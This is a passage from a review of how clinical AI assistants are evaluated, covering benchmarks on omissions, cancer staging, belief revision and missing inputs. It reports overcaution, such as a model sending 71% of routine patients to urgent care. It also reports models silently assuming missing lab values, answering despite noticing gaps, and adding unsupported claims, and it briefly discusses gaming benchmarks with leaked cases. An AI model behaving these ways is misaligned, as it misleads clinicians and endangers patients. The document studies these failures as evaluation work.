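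*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the ward assistant. It replayed 96 cardiology admissions at a Chinese teaching hospital day by day, showing the systems only what the hospital's doctors could have known at each step. The most frequent type of failure that physicians marked was omitting a time-critical action, at 42.0%, compared with 15.0% for settling on a diagnosis too early. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable final diagnosis in 91.6% of admissions, but in 35.2% of those admissions it made at least one decision along the way that could have caused moderate or severe harm. This evidence matters because NOHARM's cases are outpatient questions, mostly of low urgency, and may not represent hospital patients.

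### What the ranking of products can support

As a group, the four clinical tools did better than the general models, and their scores held up better across the altered versions of the cases. According to AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026), the 2.9% rate was for the company's own tool, LiSA, which also had the highest F1, at 86.15%. AMBOSS ranks LiSA first, ahead of OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask and Glass Health. In *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*, Mullie (2026) announced for Doximity that its product had outperformed OpenEvidence, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

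Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among the clinical tools in the rate of severe harm. With so few cases, small gaps between tools are weak evidence of a real difference. For example, three failures in 100 independent cases would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 8.5%.

General benchmarks are a poor substitute for a test of this kind. In the first version, avoidance of harm correlated only moderately (0.61 to 0.64) with two well-known general tests, one of science questions and one of users' preferences. Completeness is the share of cases in which a system recommended every action whose omission could cause at least moderate harm. It did not correlate significantly with any of the general or medical benchmarks the team examined.

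Leakage could also distort the ranking, since the team made 30% of the cases public in June 2026 and kept 70% private. To find out what cheating would look like, the researchers gave one model the public cases and their answers in its instructions, and trained another, smaller model on the same material. Both did almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the evaluated systems showed that pattern. The check would catch a product that had memorised the public cases, but probably not one whose developer had used them to learn what kind of answer the graders reward.

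Newer products need the same check. In late November 2026, Medscape announced a score of 88.6% for its Clarus model, above the previous best of 86.2%. Testing a product is cheap compared with the rest of a deployment review. The *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard* from ARISE, the Stanford–Harvard research network behind NOHARM, puts the computing cost of a full run at about $125 to $400 for a large model. The vendor has to give the testers a connection to the product.

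### Why the share of items covered is a poor measure

Counting how many checklist items a plan covers would be a simpler way to measure completeness, but it can hide the omission of critical items. In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models on Expert-Authored Clinical Reasoning* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026), clinicians drafted an ideal answer for each of five scenarios and broke it into criteria weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). The models met most of the simple criteria but only a minority of the safety-critical ones.

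| Weight | Number of criteria | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT 5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 27.3% | 34.1% | 45.5% |
| 4 | 21 | 23.8% | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| 5 | 108 | 32.4% | 32.4% | 41.7% |

The full results support a narrower claim than the inversion of clinical priority that Ismail and colleagues describe. Pass rates were higher on the trivial criteria than on nearly all the others, but only ten criteria were trivial, and pass rates show no steady fall from weight 3 upwards. The gap may largely reflect a difference between form and substance, since all three models met every criterion on style and seven of the eight on following instructions, but only 28.5% to 42.3% of those on reasoning.

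The scores are also low partly because the researchers kept a scenario only if the three models averaged below 60% on it. Of the 108 critical criteria, 55 were missed by all three models, but 33 of those 55 came from a single scenario, about a woman who is expecting twins and has severe asthma and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. In the other four scenarios, all three models missed the same 22 of 70 critical criteria, or 31%.

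A ward doctor would recognise some of these omissions. In one scenario, a patient entered hospital with a diagnosis of heart failure, and a blood marker of fluid overload later fell from 1,240 to 680. All three models kept to the original diagnosis and didn't use the drop as evidence against it. In another, none of them linked three common drugs, taken together, to the patient's kidney failure, or the kidney failure to the build-up of aspirin-like salicylate in the blood.

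A plain count of covered items can be misleading. On a checklist with 80 trivial items and 20 critical ones, a plan with Claude Opus 4.7's pass rates would cover about 80% of the list but miss 12 of the critical items. Adding more easy items would raise the coverage without making any patient safer.

As with the tasks in PhysicianBench, high coverage of individual items can hide a low rate of complete plans. If a case has six vital actions and an assistant includes each with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, it includes all six only 74% of the time. The first version of NOHARM counted a case as complete only if the system recommended every highly appropriate action. The best system did so in 67.1% of cases and the worst in 28.2%. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese clinical cases, also requires an answer to meet several conditions together, whereas HealthBench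 does not.

Jiang and colleagues cite a test of expert writing in nine fields in which models covered over two-thirds of the checklist items on average, but coverage was only weakly related to accuracy. They recommend scoring completeness and correctness separately, and capping the result when a plan omits a safety-critical item.

### Implied actions and items nobody asked for

Strict marking can overstate omissions. If the plan for the woman with pneumonia says "monitor warfarin closely" without mentioning a clotting test, a doctor would probably take the test as implied. The weighted F1 is 81.5% if that phrase gets no credit, 91.5% if it gets half credit, and 100% if it gets full credit.

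One of Ismail and colleagues' examples shows this problem. Labetalol is a standard drug for pre-eclampsia, but it can narrow the airways of someone with asthma. The rubric required the answer to call asthma a relative contraindication, meaning a reason for caution that the benefits may outweigh. The models called labetalol contraindicated outright, and the clinicians marked the criterion as missed. The models had identified the danger but failed to weigh it against the benefit. A reviewer who sees only "critical criterion not met" might think they had overlooked the danger.

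Model graders may add to the strictness. In the cardiology study by Chen and colleagues, the model grader rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the clinicians' reference ratings. The study used a different grader and different instructions from NOHARM's, so the gap can't be used to correct NOHARM's figures. A hospital that runs its own test should have clinicians read a sample of the omissions the grader flags before it counts them.

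When clinicians check the omissions that software flags, they usually find that many are real. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions that software had found in 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. At least one clinician considered 141 of them clinically meaningful, and both agreed on 71. Many of the alerts were false or debatable, but 24 of the 25 summaries had at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed.

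Another objection is that an assistant may be marked down for omitting counselling that the doctor would give anyway. A doctor who asks whether a patient can continue a cancer drug, for example, may not expect a reminder to tell the patient which symptoms should prompt a return to hospital. Wu and colleagues removed each category of action in turn, including counselling, and found that the ranking of the systems and the main conclusions changed little. This doesn't show how many severe omissions would remain, so a hospital that doesn't want counselling in its drafts should ask for the rate of severe omissions with counselling excluded.

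Some omissions also disappear when the user asks for a complete plan. General models, unlike the clinical tools, needed such an instruction to reach their best scores. A test of the ward assistant should therefore use the exact instructions the vendor builds into the product. A model might also leave out information because of who seems to be asking, which a test with one fixed prompt can't detect.

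### Whose judgement of harm?

The severity ratings come from physicians at academic medical centres, and other hospitals may practise differently. Wu and colleagues reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by assigning specialists from different institutions to the same case where possible and editing out advice that made sense only at one hospital. In the nivolumab case, one of the better answers proposed restarting the drug only in a unit with intensive care, which a small hospital may have to arrange elsewhere. Ismail and colleagues relied mostly on British and American guidance. One of their critical criteria required the plan to rule out resuscitation if a patient with a ruptured aorta lost cardiac output during transfer, and doctors in another health system might not accept that.

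Even within one system, clinicians disagree about severity. NOHARM reports 95.5% concordance on appropriate and inappropriate actions, but it counts three ratings as concordant if they differ by no more than two points. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as agreement that an action is appropriate, although they mean mild, moderate and severe harm. In the first version, an error counted as severe only if all three raters called it severe, so disagreements would have lowered the severe-harm rate.

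Agreement was much lower on a harder test, in which Chen and colleagues asked ten people with clinical backgrounds whether each of 50 errors carried moderate or severe potential harm. The raters' kappa was only 0.16, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The tasks and measures are too different for a direct comparison with NOHARM, but the result is a reason to treat a severe-harm rate as one panel's judgement. Chen and colleagues recommend that the hospital's own clinicians approve the acceptable actions, time limits and harm thresholds before anyone uses them to judge a product. For the ward assistant, the hospital's physicians and pharmacists could start with the items they would call severe.

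### Long answers and needless caution

If a benchmark deducts points for omissions, a system can raise its score by mentioning everything. OpenAI's length adjustment for HealthBench Professional gives an idea of the size of this effect. It subtracts 2.94 points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000, according to *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026). KMed-31B, a medical model whose answers averaged about 4,400 characters, lost about seven points, and GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 3,100, lost about three.

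Length doesn't seem to explain the NOHARM results. When Wu and colleagues penalized answers longer than the longest expert reference, the ranking of the systems stayed almost the same. In the first version, the number of actions a model recommended did not correlate significantly with its number of harmful errors. But systems with more complete plans also tended to recommend more actions of uncertain value (r = −0.69 between completeness and restraint, the tendency to avoid such actions). Systems with a middle level of restraint avoided harm best, and GPT-5, which recommended sparingly by default, did better when its instructions encouraged it to recommend more.

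Too much caution is also a problem. Cortico (2026), a Canadian company that sells software to clinics, tested 11 models on 250 simulated patients. GPT-5.2 had the best safety pass rate, 97.6%, but it also recommended urgent care for 71% of the routine cases. On Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, a policy of sending every patient for urgent care with a warning of a possible heart attack now scores zero. A model loses seven points for missing a serious case and one for escalating a harmless one. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, 73.5, but no clear lead over its nearest rivals. Current models can therefore do much better than blanket caution.

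A doctor with 20 drafts to sign may miss an essential test in a list of 30 suggestions almost as easily as one that was left out. NOHARM ran its test with limits of 200 and 500 words, and also with no instructions. A hospital can do the same on its own records, limiting drafts to the length its doctors will read, and count the critical actions missing from each draft and the unnecessary ones in it.

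## At which steps of care and reasoning does it fail?

Most of the severe errors in NOHARM, which tests advice given at a single moment in each case, were omissions. Over the course of an illness, the main kind of error changes with the task. The most detailed evidence comes from *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*. Its benchmark, NPC-RubricBench, covers the care of patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma (a cancer of the upper throat behind the nose) from first tests to check-ups after treatment.

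### Six phases of one cancer

The researchers used the records of 405 patients at two Chinese hospitals. They divided care into six phases and, for each phase that a patient's record covered well enough, chose one point where a doctor had to make a decision. This produced 941 cases. The researchers gave the models only what the record contained at that point, so a model planning the first tests did not have the biopsy result. Three specialists in this cancer led the writing of 17,688 marking criteria, about 19 per case. The researchers then tested 30 models, from GPT-5.1 to small models that a hospital could run on its own computers.

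The table gives omissions and errors as percentages of the criteria about decisions, pooled over all 30 models. The last column shows the best model's decision quality score out of 100.

| Phase | The model's task | Decisions left out | Wrong decisions | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-up | Choose the tests needed for diagnosis and staging | 33.4% | 0.3% | 96.7 |
| Diagnosis | State the diagnosis, usually from a pathology report | 11.3% | 15.4% | 94.7 |
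| Staging | Classify how far the cancer has spread | 3.1% | 48.2% | 56.0 |
| Treatment | Choose treatments and their order | 19.3% | 3.2% | 94.3 |
| Toxicity | Recognise and manage side effects | 16.6% | 7.1% | 83.9 |
| Follow-up | Judge the result and plan check-ups | 30.4% | 1.0% | 82.0 |

The 30 models' decision quality ranged from 56.8 to 94.7 in diagnosis and from 8.9 to 56.0 in staging. Every model scored above its own six-phase average in diagnosis and below it in staging.

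In work-up, the models often proposed a biopsy and scans but left out hepatitis B screening, organ function tests, or the hearing and dental checks that should come before treatment. In staging, they usually gave an answer but misjudged which structures the tumour had invaded, counted unremarkable lymph nodes as cancerous, or applied the wrong rule for combining the findings. Reminding the models to be thorough might help with work-up, but it won't correct a misapplied staging rule.

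These averages include many weak models. GPT-5.1 left out only 1.9% of work-up decisions but got 29.4% of staging decisions wrong. If a vendor builds on a strong model, a committee may find many classification errors but few of the missing tests that dominate the pooled figures.

The marking scheme partly explains the low staging scores. A correct item earns 1 point, a partly correct one 0.5, an omission 0 and an error −0.5. Suppose a case is marked on the extent of the tumour (T), spread to lymph nodes (N), spread to distant organs (M), and the overall stage, which follows from the other three. A model that misreads a lymph node can get both N and the overall stage wrong and score (1 + 1 − 0.5 − 0.5) ÷ 4 = 25%. Leaving both blank would score 50%. With 48.2% of decisions wrong, the penalty lowers the average staging score by up to 24 points. The penalty is reasonable, since a wrong stage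 can lead to too much or too little treatment, but the marking does not weight errors by severity.

### Using the evidence and still deciding wrongly

NPC-RubricBench marks each answer separately on five dimensions:

- decision quality: whether the judgement or plan is right
- evidence grounding: whether the answer uses the key findings in the record
- status determination: whether it describes the patient's current state correctly and recognises when the evidence is too thin for a decision
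- evidence faithfulness: whether it avoids claims that the record does not support
- safety adherence: whether it respects contraindications and other safety limits

A model can do well on evidence grounding and badly on decision quality. In work-up, GPT-5.1 and a small medical model, HealthGPT-Pro-4B, scored nearly the same on evidence grounding (94.3 and 93.1), but 96.7 and 37.3 on decision quality. Both picked out the relevant findings, but a work-up plan must also name the tests that are still missing, which the small model often failed to do.

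Staging has a different extra step, in which the model must use rules specific to this cancer to turn a phrase in a scan report into a category. In staging, GPT-5.1 scored 90.0 for evidence grounding, 73.1 for status determination and 54.2 for decision quality. On the ward, a draft could likewise quote the woman's kidney results correctly and then give the wrong antibiotic dose. A reviewer who checks only that the draft cites the right results would miss the error.

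As with the individual checks in PhysicianBench, a model can have a high average safety score and still break rules often, because an answer that breaks one rule in five still scores 80. Averaged over all phases, the models scored between 77.5 and 97.1 for safety adherence, but the median model broke at least one safety criterion in 37.6% of treatment cases and 87.7% of staging cases. In the treatment phase, one version of the open model Qwen3.6-27B averaged 95.1 for safety and broke a rule in 26.6% of cases. For the ward assistant, a committee should ask for the share of drafts with at least one violation and then read those drafts.

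Unsupported claims became more common later in care. The median model made at least one unsupported claim in 7.5% of diagnosis cases, 46.1% of toxicity cases and 50.6% of follow-up cases. This may be partly because the later phases draw on information scattered over months of notes.

### Broad requests and checklists

The main results came from focused requests, such as asking for the patient's cancer stage. The researchers repeated the test with two other wordings, using the same records and marking criteria. In the broad version, they asked only for the patient's current status and the next step. In the checklist version, they named each element the answer should cover, such as T, N, M, the supporting evidence and the overall stage.

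Broad requests lowered the average decision quality of all 30 models, by a median of 10.5 points. The drop was greatest where omissions were already common, with lower scores in 88% of work-up answers and 76% of follow-up answers. Scores for status determination also fell in 71% of work-up answers. In one example, a model's answer to the broad request omitted the biopsy, the search for distant spread and the routine blood tests, all of which it had included for the focused request. Decision quality in diagnosis hardly changed, staying the same in 85% of answers.

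Some of this loss may be an artefact of the rubric, which requires the full list even when a doctor asks for "the next step" and may want only one.

Checklist requests improved decision quality in 28 of the 30 models, but the median gain across all 30 was only 2.2 points. Status determination improved in over 40% of work-up and toxicity answers. In staging and treatment, evidence grounding improved about as often as it worsened. Evidence faithfulness dropped in 28 models and safety adherence in 19. Models seem to add content because the checklist has a heading for it. In one toxicity case, the checklist answer added a useful grading of the patient's mouth sores. But it also said the patient had an inflamed gullet, which nobody had confirmed, and advised pausing radiotherapy without checking whether the patient was still receiving it.

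"Draft an assessment and plan" is a fairly broad request. A vendor that finds omissions in the ward assistant's drafts may well add a checklist to the assistant's built-in instructions. The hospital should then repeat its checks for unsupported claims and safety violations as well as its count of omissions.

### Settling on one diagnosis too early

Other studies divide the work by type of reasoning instead of phase of care. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. For each case, the models first chose the differential diagnosis (every diagnosis worth considering), then the tests, the final diagnosis and the treatment. Failure rates were lowest for the final diagnosis and often exceeded 80% for the differential diagnosis.

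The 80% failure rate depends heavily on the marking, because an answer failed unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. A model that judges each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently, gets all ten right only 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20). Rao and colleagues also ran a regression on accuracy, which put differential diagnosis about 21 points below final diagnosis, a real gap but a much smaller one than the failure rate suggests.

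Rao and colleagues interpret the result as premature closure. Their marking can't establish this, because it would fail a model for listing too many diagnoses as well as for listing too few. They also switched off web search and, where possible, the models' reasoning settings, and they had no comparison group of clinicians. In the cardiology admissions that Chen and colleagues replayed, physicians marked early closure as a failure, which is more direct evidence that the problem occurs in hospital care. For the woman with pneumonia, a draft that names only pneumonia will be right on most mornings, but it will be least useful when her breathlessness comes from heart failure.

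### Revising a judgement when new results arrive

Medical schools use the script concordance test to examine how doctors revise their opinions. Each question gives a case, a possible diagnosis or treatment, and a new fact. The doctor rates how far the fact changes the likelihood of that option, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), and the marker compares the rating with those of an expert panel. The right answer is often 0. For example, a normal potassium result should not make pneumonia seem more or less likely.

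McCoy and colleagues gave 750 such questions to language models. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary of the published study, OpenAI's o3 scored highest of ten models, at 67.8%. The human comparison group included 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. The models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but did not match senior residents or attending physicians. Jiang and colleagues report that the models chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely. University of Alberta's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) adds that the models often failed to recognise irrelevant information.

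*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to 194 real emergency cases with 787 questions. At each step, a model received a new finding, rated its effect and ranked up to five possible diagnoses. Eight models' agreement with the physicians' consensus ranged from 0.54 to 0.69 on a kappa scale that gives partial credit for near misses. Two physicians working independently gave the same rating only 52.6% of the time.

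The tendency to overreact differed greatly between products. On the same cases, Claude 4.5 Thinking gave a rating other than 0 in 737 instances and GPT-5.2 Thinking in 323. Extra reasoning did not help either model in this test. A committee therefore can't assume that every assistant is overconfident, or that a reasoning mode will correct overconfidence.

It is less clear why the models fail. GPT-5.2 Thinking put the correct diagnosis first in 70.1% of cases, and in 88.1% when it also received the physicians' notes on why each finding mattered. The notes contained no new facts about the patient, so missing medical knowledge is probably not the whole explanation. But some notes nearly revealed the answer, for instance by calling one option the least likely.

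Accuracy also fell as evidence accumulated, which Mehandru and colleagues attribute to early mistakes that carry over into later steps. But seven of the eight models did worse when they received all the evidence at once and only had to choose a diagnosis from the list, which doesn't fit this explanation well. Differences between the two sets of instructions may explain that result, but it isn't clear that the sequence of steps caused the drop in accuracy.

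### Losing the doubt in the record

An assistant can also distort a judgement that someone else has already made. For example, a radiologist might write "possible fluid around the lung", and the assistant's draft might list the fluid as a fact. Du and colleagues measured this in *Possible or Definite?* (2026) by having models rewrite clinical texts, in one task into plain language for patients. They checked whether each finding was kept and whether its certainty changed, with separate counts for hedged findings that became definite and findings that became vaguer.

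Jiang and colleagues report a test of 1,200 documents and more than 9,000 statements on a five-level scale of certainty. The models kept the original level in under half of the cases. Rewriting a document is simpler than drafting a plan, so this result should worry anyone who considers summarising the safe part of the job.

However, the original wording sometimes needs to change. Monday's "possible pneumonia" should become "pneumonia" if Wednesday's scan confirms it. Jiang and colleagues found no rubric for uncertainty that should change as the record grows. A hospital can start by collecting phrases such as "possible" and "cannot exclude" from its own radiology reports and having a clinician check what happened to each one in the drafts.

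### How far the results carry over

The exact percentages from NPC-RubricBench apply only to its own cases. It covers one cancer, treated mainly with radiotherapy, and the researchers wrote all the prompts in Chinese. They also deliberately added uncommon situations, so the error rates don't estimate how often the models would err in ordinary care. The models' scores for decision quality agreed closely between the two hospitals (a concordance of 0.95, where 1 is perfect). This suggests that the results don't depend on one hospital's record-keeping, but it doesn't show whether they apply to other diseases.

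The high scores for diagnosis carry over least well to real clinical notes. In NPC-RubricBench, a pathology report had usually established the diagnosis already, and in the vignettes of Rao and colleagues, earlier steps had supplied the findings. When models worked from real emergency notes without a list of options, final diagnosis was the hardest decision Mehandru and colleagues tested. The best model matched the recorded diagnosis code in 39.9% of cases and the broader disease category in 45.1%. Matching a code is a strict standard, but the contrast suggests that models diagnose well when the record already contains most of the answer.

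The format of a test can change whether a model appears better or worse than doctors. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 58.2% on the script concordance questions, below the level of senior doctors. But in experiments by Brodeur and colleagues, which Mehandru and colleagues say used the same model, it matched or exceeded physicians at reasoning under uncertainty. Newer models have since replaced all those in the belief-revision studies. The studies' results are good reasons to run a particular test on a current product, but they are poor predictors of its score.

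Models probably also struggle to apply rules in tasks other than staging. Medical calculation was also the weakest area for the leading models in InclusionMed, and clinicians on general wards constantly turn findings into scores and doses, though they rarely stage cancers.

### A sub-task table for the ward assistant

A committee can use these findings by making a table of the assistant's sub-tasks and writing down, for each one, an omission and an error that would matter. For the woman with pneumonia, the table might look like this.

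| Sub-task | What the draft might leave out | What it might get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| List current drugs and allergies | Warfarin, which appears only in a letter | A drug she stopped last year |
| Carry over existing diagnoses | Her irregular heartbeat | "Possible" fluid around the lung stated as fact |
| Explain a new symptom | Heart failure as an alternative | Pneumonia blamed for a symptom it doesn't explain |
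| Score severity and set doses | Any adjustment for her kidneys | A miscounted severity score |
| Choose treatment | An antibiotic that covers the likely bacteria | Amoxicillin, despite her allergy |
| Plan monitoring and follow-up | Clotting tests | Clotting tests far too late |
| Revise yesterday's plan | A response to a positive blood culture | A new antibiotic because of an irrelevant result |

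Testing every cell thoroughly would take hundreds of records, although one record can test several cells. Even if the assistant passes all 60 cases in a cell, its true failure rate there could plausibly be as high as about 5%. The committee therefore has to choose which cells to test thoroughly. It can rank them by how likely the failure is, how much harm it could do, and how easily the ward doctor would miss it.

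Missing clotting tests rank high on all three counts because follow-up was among the phases with the most omissions in NPC-RubricBench, and this omission is dangerous and hard to spot. The missing warfarin also belongs in the first round because it would also cause errors in the treatment and monitoring rows.

The first error to test for is a wrong severity score. Doctors often use CURB-65 for pneumonia, which gives one point each for confusion, high urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. The woman gets one point for her age, and an out-of-date urea result could wrongly add or remove another. The doctor would have to recalculate the total to notice the mistake. Reviewers can also test for this error quickly, because checking the total against a correct answer takes seconds.

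The committee would test new symptoms next, using cases from the first hours after admission, before a scan or a specialist has provided the diagnosis. Testing whether the assistant carries over well-documented diagnoses can wait, except for how it words uncertain findings. The amoxicillin error is easier to spot, and many prescribing systems would raise an alert, but it could do so much harm that the committee should check for it in every draft it reads, whichever cell the case was meant to test.

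## Can it track many inputs and notice when one is missing?

Overlooking the warfarin and scoring the pneumonia with an old urea result are both failures to track inputs. An assistant that avoids such errors can still fail to notice that the record lacks something the plan needs, such as a recent kidney test.

To track an input, a model has to find it in the record and use it correctly. No text marks a missing input, so to notice one the model has to work out what the decision requires and check whether the record contains it.

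A draft that misses a gap usually looks finished. Suppose the woman's plan starts levofloxacin, an antibiotic unrelated to penicillin that leaves the body mainly through the kidneys. Doctors often estimate kidney function with the Cockcroft-Gault formula, which uses creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. For a woman, the formula is

clearance (mL/min) = 0.85 × (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

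The patient is a 76-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL. Her creatinine clearance is about 28 mL/min, and the usual levofloxacin dose at that level is 750 mg every second day. If the creatinine result is missing and the model assumes a normal value of 0.8, the estimated clearance doubles to about 57 and the plan becomes 750 mg every day. Because "levofloxacin 750 mg daily" is an ordinary line in a treatment plan, the doctor can't tell from reading it that the model made up the creatinine value.

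### AbsenceBench

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models notice missing text, using tasks that need no medical knowledge. The researchers deleted about one line in ten from each of a set of poems, number sequences and sets of code changes, then gave a model both the original and the shortened version and asked it to list the missing lines. The benchmark has 4,302 such tasks, most of them a few pages long. It is scored by F1, so a model can't do well by copying out the whole original. A simple computer program could get every task right.

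Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, scored highest of the 14 models, at 71.2%. No model scored above 40.0% on the code changes. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a concern for a hospital ward, where one absent result may be the only gap in a long record.

Fu and colleagues then tested whether three models could find lines inserted from the Harry Potter books. All three scored close to 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. The table shows how the same models did with deletions, first with no trace of the missing line and then with a marker in its place.

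| Model | Poems, no marker | Poems, marker | Code, no marker | Code, marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5% | 87.4% | 35.7% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.2% | 50.4% | 31.3% | 46.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8% | 60.7% | 29.0% | 46.8% |

The benchmark probably exaggerates the contrast between insertions and deletions. A sentence about Hogwarts stands out in a block of code even to someone who has never seen the original, whereas the deleted lines were ordinary. A fairer comparison would insert ordinary lines. The models tested are all several generations old, so their scores don't show how a current product would perform. The benchmark is still useful for its method, which tests the ability to notice a gap separately from medical knowledge, and for the explanation it led to.

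### Why gaps are hard to notice

Fu and colleagues suspect that models overlook missing text because of the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that selects which earlier text to use. As the model produces each word, it gives a weight to every position in the text before it and draws most on the positions with the highest weights. A deleted line has no position, so it can't receive any weight. Adding the markers tested this idea by giving the model something to attend to, and its scores rose.

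This evidence supports the explanation but doesn't settle it. A marker also shows where each gap is and how many there are, which would help any reader, whatever the cause of the difficulty. And if the lack of a position were the whole problem, the markers should have raised the scores on code to about the level for insertions, but the scores remained more than 20 points below it.

Later work suggests that missing items are hard to notice because finding them requires a search. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers, some with wrong entries and some with missing ones. When two entries were missing, the models recovered them only 10% to 15% of the time, although they suggested about one addition per list even when the list was complete. A reviewer can judge a wrong entry by looking at it, but has to think of a missing one from among countless possibilities.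 More capable models added entries more readily but were no better at finding the right ones.

Having nothing specific to search for can't explain the AbsenceBench results, because the original document contains every line the model needs to find. That explanation fits the ward better, since nobody has a complete version of the woman's record to compare with the real one. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar view after finding that model graders often miss omissions in clinical notes. The question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing specific to check. Rewording the question hardly helped the graders, but having them list the expected facts and look for each one helped somewhat. Whichever explanation is right, a hospital should tell the assistant specifically what to look for.

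### Incomplete cases in medicine

A missing input matters only if it could change the decision. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) is built around this point, using 16 clinical scores, each with a threshold T for a decision. When some items are missing, the total can range from a minimum, S_min, to a maximum, S_max. The decision is settled if S_min ≥ T or S_max < T, and open otherwise.

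Suppose the threshold for closer monitoring is a CURB-65 pneumonia score of 2. The woman has one point for her age. If her urea result is missing and the other three items are normal, her total is 1 or 2, so the assistant should ask for the result because it determines whether she reaches the threshold. If she is also confused and breathing fast, her total is 3 or 4, and the assistant should recommend closer monitoring without waiting for the urea result.

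Watanabe and colleagues tested eight models on 94 cases, giving each model only the scores it could explain correctly. The possible answers were that the patient met the threshold, that the patient did not, or "unable to determine." The table shows how often four of the models were right. The cautious prompt included instructions to reason step by step and to choose "unable to determine" when unsure.

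| Model | Complete case | Settled despite a gap | Left open by a gap | Settled, cautious prompt | Open, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 85% | 11% | 85% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 43% | 100% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97% | 93% | 57% | 93% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% | 81% | 64% | 62% | 86% |

GPT-5.2 could explain the scores and apply them to complete cases, so lack of knowledge can't explain why it recognised only about one open case in nine with the basic prompt. In 102 of the 125 errors the researchers examined that were made with step-by-step reasoning, the model had assumed a plausible value for the missing item and carried on, as in the levofloxacin example.

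In tests by Watanabe and colleagues, a cautious prompt made Llama 4 Maverick refuse more cases that it could have settled, but Gemini 3 Pro improved on the open cases without doing worse on the settled ones. The Gemini result is more encouraging than their conclusion that fewer premature answers inevitably mean more needless refusals. The number of cases is small, so a vendor's prompt needs its own test.

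Newer models can do much better when they have help. *Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases covering five risk scores and the Cockcroft-Gault formula. In half of them, the note didn't contain enough information to determine the patient's category. The model had a list of the inputs each calculation needs and could question a simulated clinician. It chose the right category in 99.6% of cases and answered too early in 0.2%. The newer model, the list and the chance to ask questions may all have contributed, but the study can't separate their effects.

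Without such help, models often answer despite missing information. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) withheld the second half of a user's last message. One response gave a detailed three-month plan for postpartum depression without acknowledging that important information might be missing. Gemini 3.5 Flash recognised that the message was cut off but answered anyway. These examples don't show how common the failure is.

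The Gemini example matters for marking because a model can recognise that information is missing without acting on it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found the same pattern outside medicine, where models recognised that a question lacked essential information and still gave a definite answer. Training improved both recognition and action, but a gap between them remained. A draft for the woman might likewise note that no creatinine result is available and then recommend 750 mg a day.

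Products also differ in how often they ask for missing information. *PSEBench* (2026) tested models on sorting reports of patient-safety incidents, 1,362 of which lacked a necessary fact. The Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 families asked roughly one question per case, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash often didn't ask. All three specialised medical models almost never asked. Llama 3.1 8B asked four or more questions in most cases but recovered few of the missing facts. A committee therefore shouldn't assume that a product built on a medical model will notice missing information, or treat its questions as evidence that it does.

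Telling models to ask follow-up questions can even lower their diagnostic accuracy, as it did on MediQ, an earlier benchmark described in *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026). Gaps are also harder to notice in a patient's history than in a score with a fixed list of items. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study that cut patients' histories to 20% of their content. The share of cases in which a model recognised that it couldn't yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%, and its list of possible diagnoses didn't get longer.

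### Dates, trends and replaced entries

Tracking becomes harder when a record covers years. *TIMER* (Cui, Unell and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, now called TIMER-Eval, built from records at an academic medical centre that span about three and a half years on average. A language model wrote questions that each depend on evidence from more than one date, and attached the dates of the evidence for each answer. Three clinicians scored a sample of 100 questions, giving them an average of 98 out of 100 for factual accuracy but only 80 for how much reasoning over time they required.

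Earlier tests mostly covered recent events. In MedAlign, 55.3% of the clinician-written questions concerned the last quarter of the patient's record. A model could do well on such a test while missing a severe drug reaction from ten years ago.

There were three kinds of errors in TIMER-Eval. Some answers used data from outside the period in question. When asked about a patient's weight over the past year, Llama 3.1 8B described a rise from 61.9 to 68 kg in 2021, although the record went on to 2023, when the patient weighed 64 kg. Other answers got a trend wrong, for instance by reporting an improvement in hearing that the record didn't show. A third group confused the order of events, as when the model gave a child's height at age 8 as the height at age 9.

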